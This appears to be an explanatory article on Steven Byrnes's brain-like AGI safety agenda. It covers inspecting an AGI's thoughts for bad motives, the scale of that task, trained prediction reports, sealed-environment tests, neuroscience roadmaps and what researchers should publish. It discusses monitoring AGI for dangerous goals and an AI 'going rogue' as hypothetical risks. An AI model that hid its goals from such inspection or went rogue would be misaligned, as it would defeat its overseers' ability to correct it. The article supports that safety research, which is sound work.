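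### Looking inside

Programmers might catch bad motives by inspecting the AGI's thoughts. Byrnes supports this work but doesn't think anyone should rely on it. He has doubts about reading the AGI's huge, constantly changing model of the world, and he worries that a company that kept pausing its AGI to check it could lose to a competitor that didn't.

The scale alone is daunting. If an AGI's model of the world had 5 million entries and each took ten minutes to examine, the work would take

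5,000,000 × 10 / 60 ≈ 833,000 hours

or more than 400 years for one person working full time.

One reader pointed out that the brainstem receives simple signals from the Thought Assessors, so it never has to understand a chess player's thoughts about chess. Engineers could likewise train an AGI to report predictions about things people understand, such as whether a plan would make the climate unlivable, and ignore the rest of its thoughts. This would greatly reduce the work, but someone would still have to choose the right predictions and make sure they stayed accurate as the AGI learned. Byrnes would combine such methods with tests in a sealed environment, though he doubts that the combination would be enough.

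### Other agendas from neuroscience

In 2024 Patrick Mineault and colleagues, including Marblestone and Zador, published *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap that takes a broader view of what the brain could contribute. They proposed building detailed models of animals' senses and bodies, training AI partly on brain recordings, and using neuroscientists' methods to examine artificial networks. Some of these proposals aim to make AI more robust. For example, a tiny change to a picture can make a network mistake one object for another, and a network that saw more as people do might avoid the mistake. But an AGI with reliable perception could still have dangerous goals, so the roadmap's proposal to infer the brain's own training signals is the most relevant to Byrnes's problem.

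Marblestone would also compare the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts. Voles show the appeal and difficulty of this approach. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, while closely related meadow voles mostly don't, and for years researchers attributed much of the difference to receptors for the hormone oxytocin. In 2023, Kristen Berendzen and colleagues reported that prairie voles without working oxytocin receptors still formed pairs. Marblestone also mentions Geoffrey Hinton's hope that AI could have something like a maternal instinct, since a baby has great influence over a much more capable mother. He calls the idea wacky-sounding but thinks it could become a research programme. He warns that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not carry over to a superintelligence.

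*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that safety depends mainly on an AI refusing to go rogue, and that the motives behind the refusal needn't be especially human-like. This is less demanding than making an AGI want good things for the whole future. But the refusal would have to persist through continual learning, and Byrnes would still ask what reward could produce it.

### What should researchers publish?

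Neuroscience that could make brain-like AGI safer could also help somebody build it sooner. *Conclusion*, the final post in Byrnes's series, separates the question of how the brain's reinforcement learning works from the question of what its reward function is. Answering the first could give engineers a powerful learner, while answering the second could help them make that learner care about people. Byrnes would therefore like neuroscientists to study the innate drives before they work out how the cortex learns.

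The order matters because somebody who had only the learning method could still run it with a crude reward, while knowing only how human social drives work wouldn't let anyone build a powerful system. But the two subjects overlap. A better curiosity drive could make a system more capable as well as safer, and maps of whole brains would help research on both subjects. Designers may also need to know how the cortex learns before they can predict what goals a given reward will produce in an AGI.

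Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in a safety plan. Byrnes publishes his own work on social drives and asks for criticism. He says that most groups working towards brain-like AGI, including Astera, where he works, are committed to publishing their ideas and code promptly. If one of them discovers how the cortex learns, others could soon build on the discovery, so work on social drives would have to be well advanced by then to influence the first reward functions.
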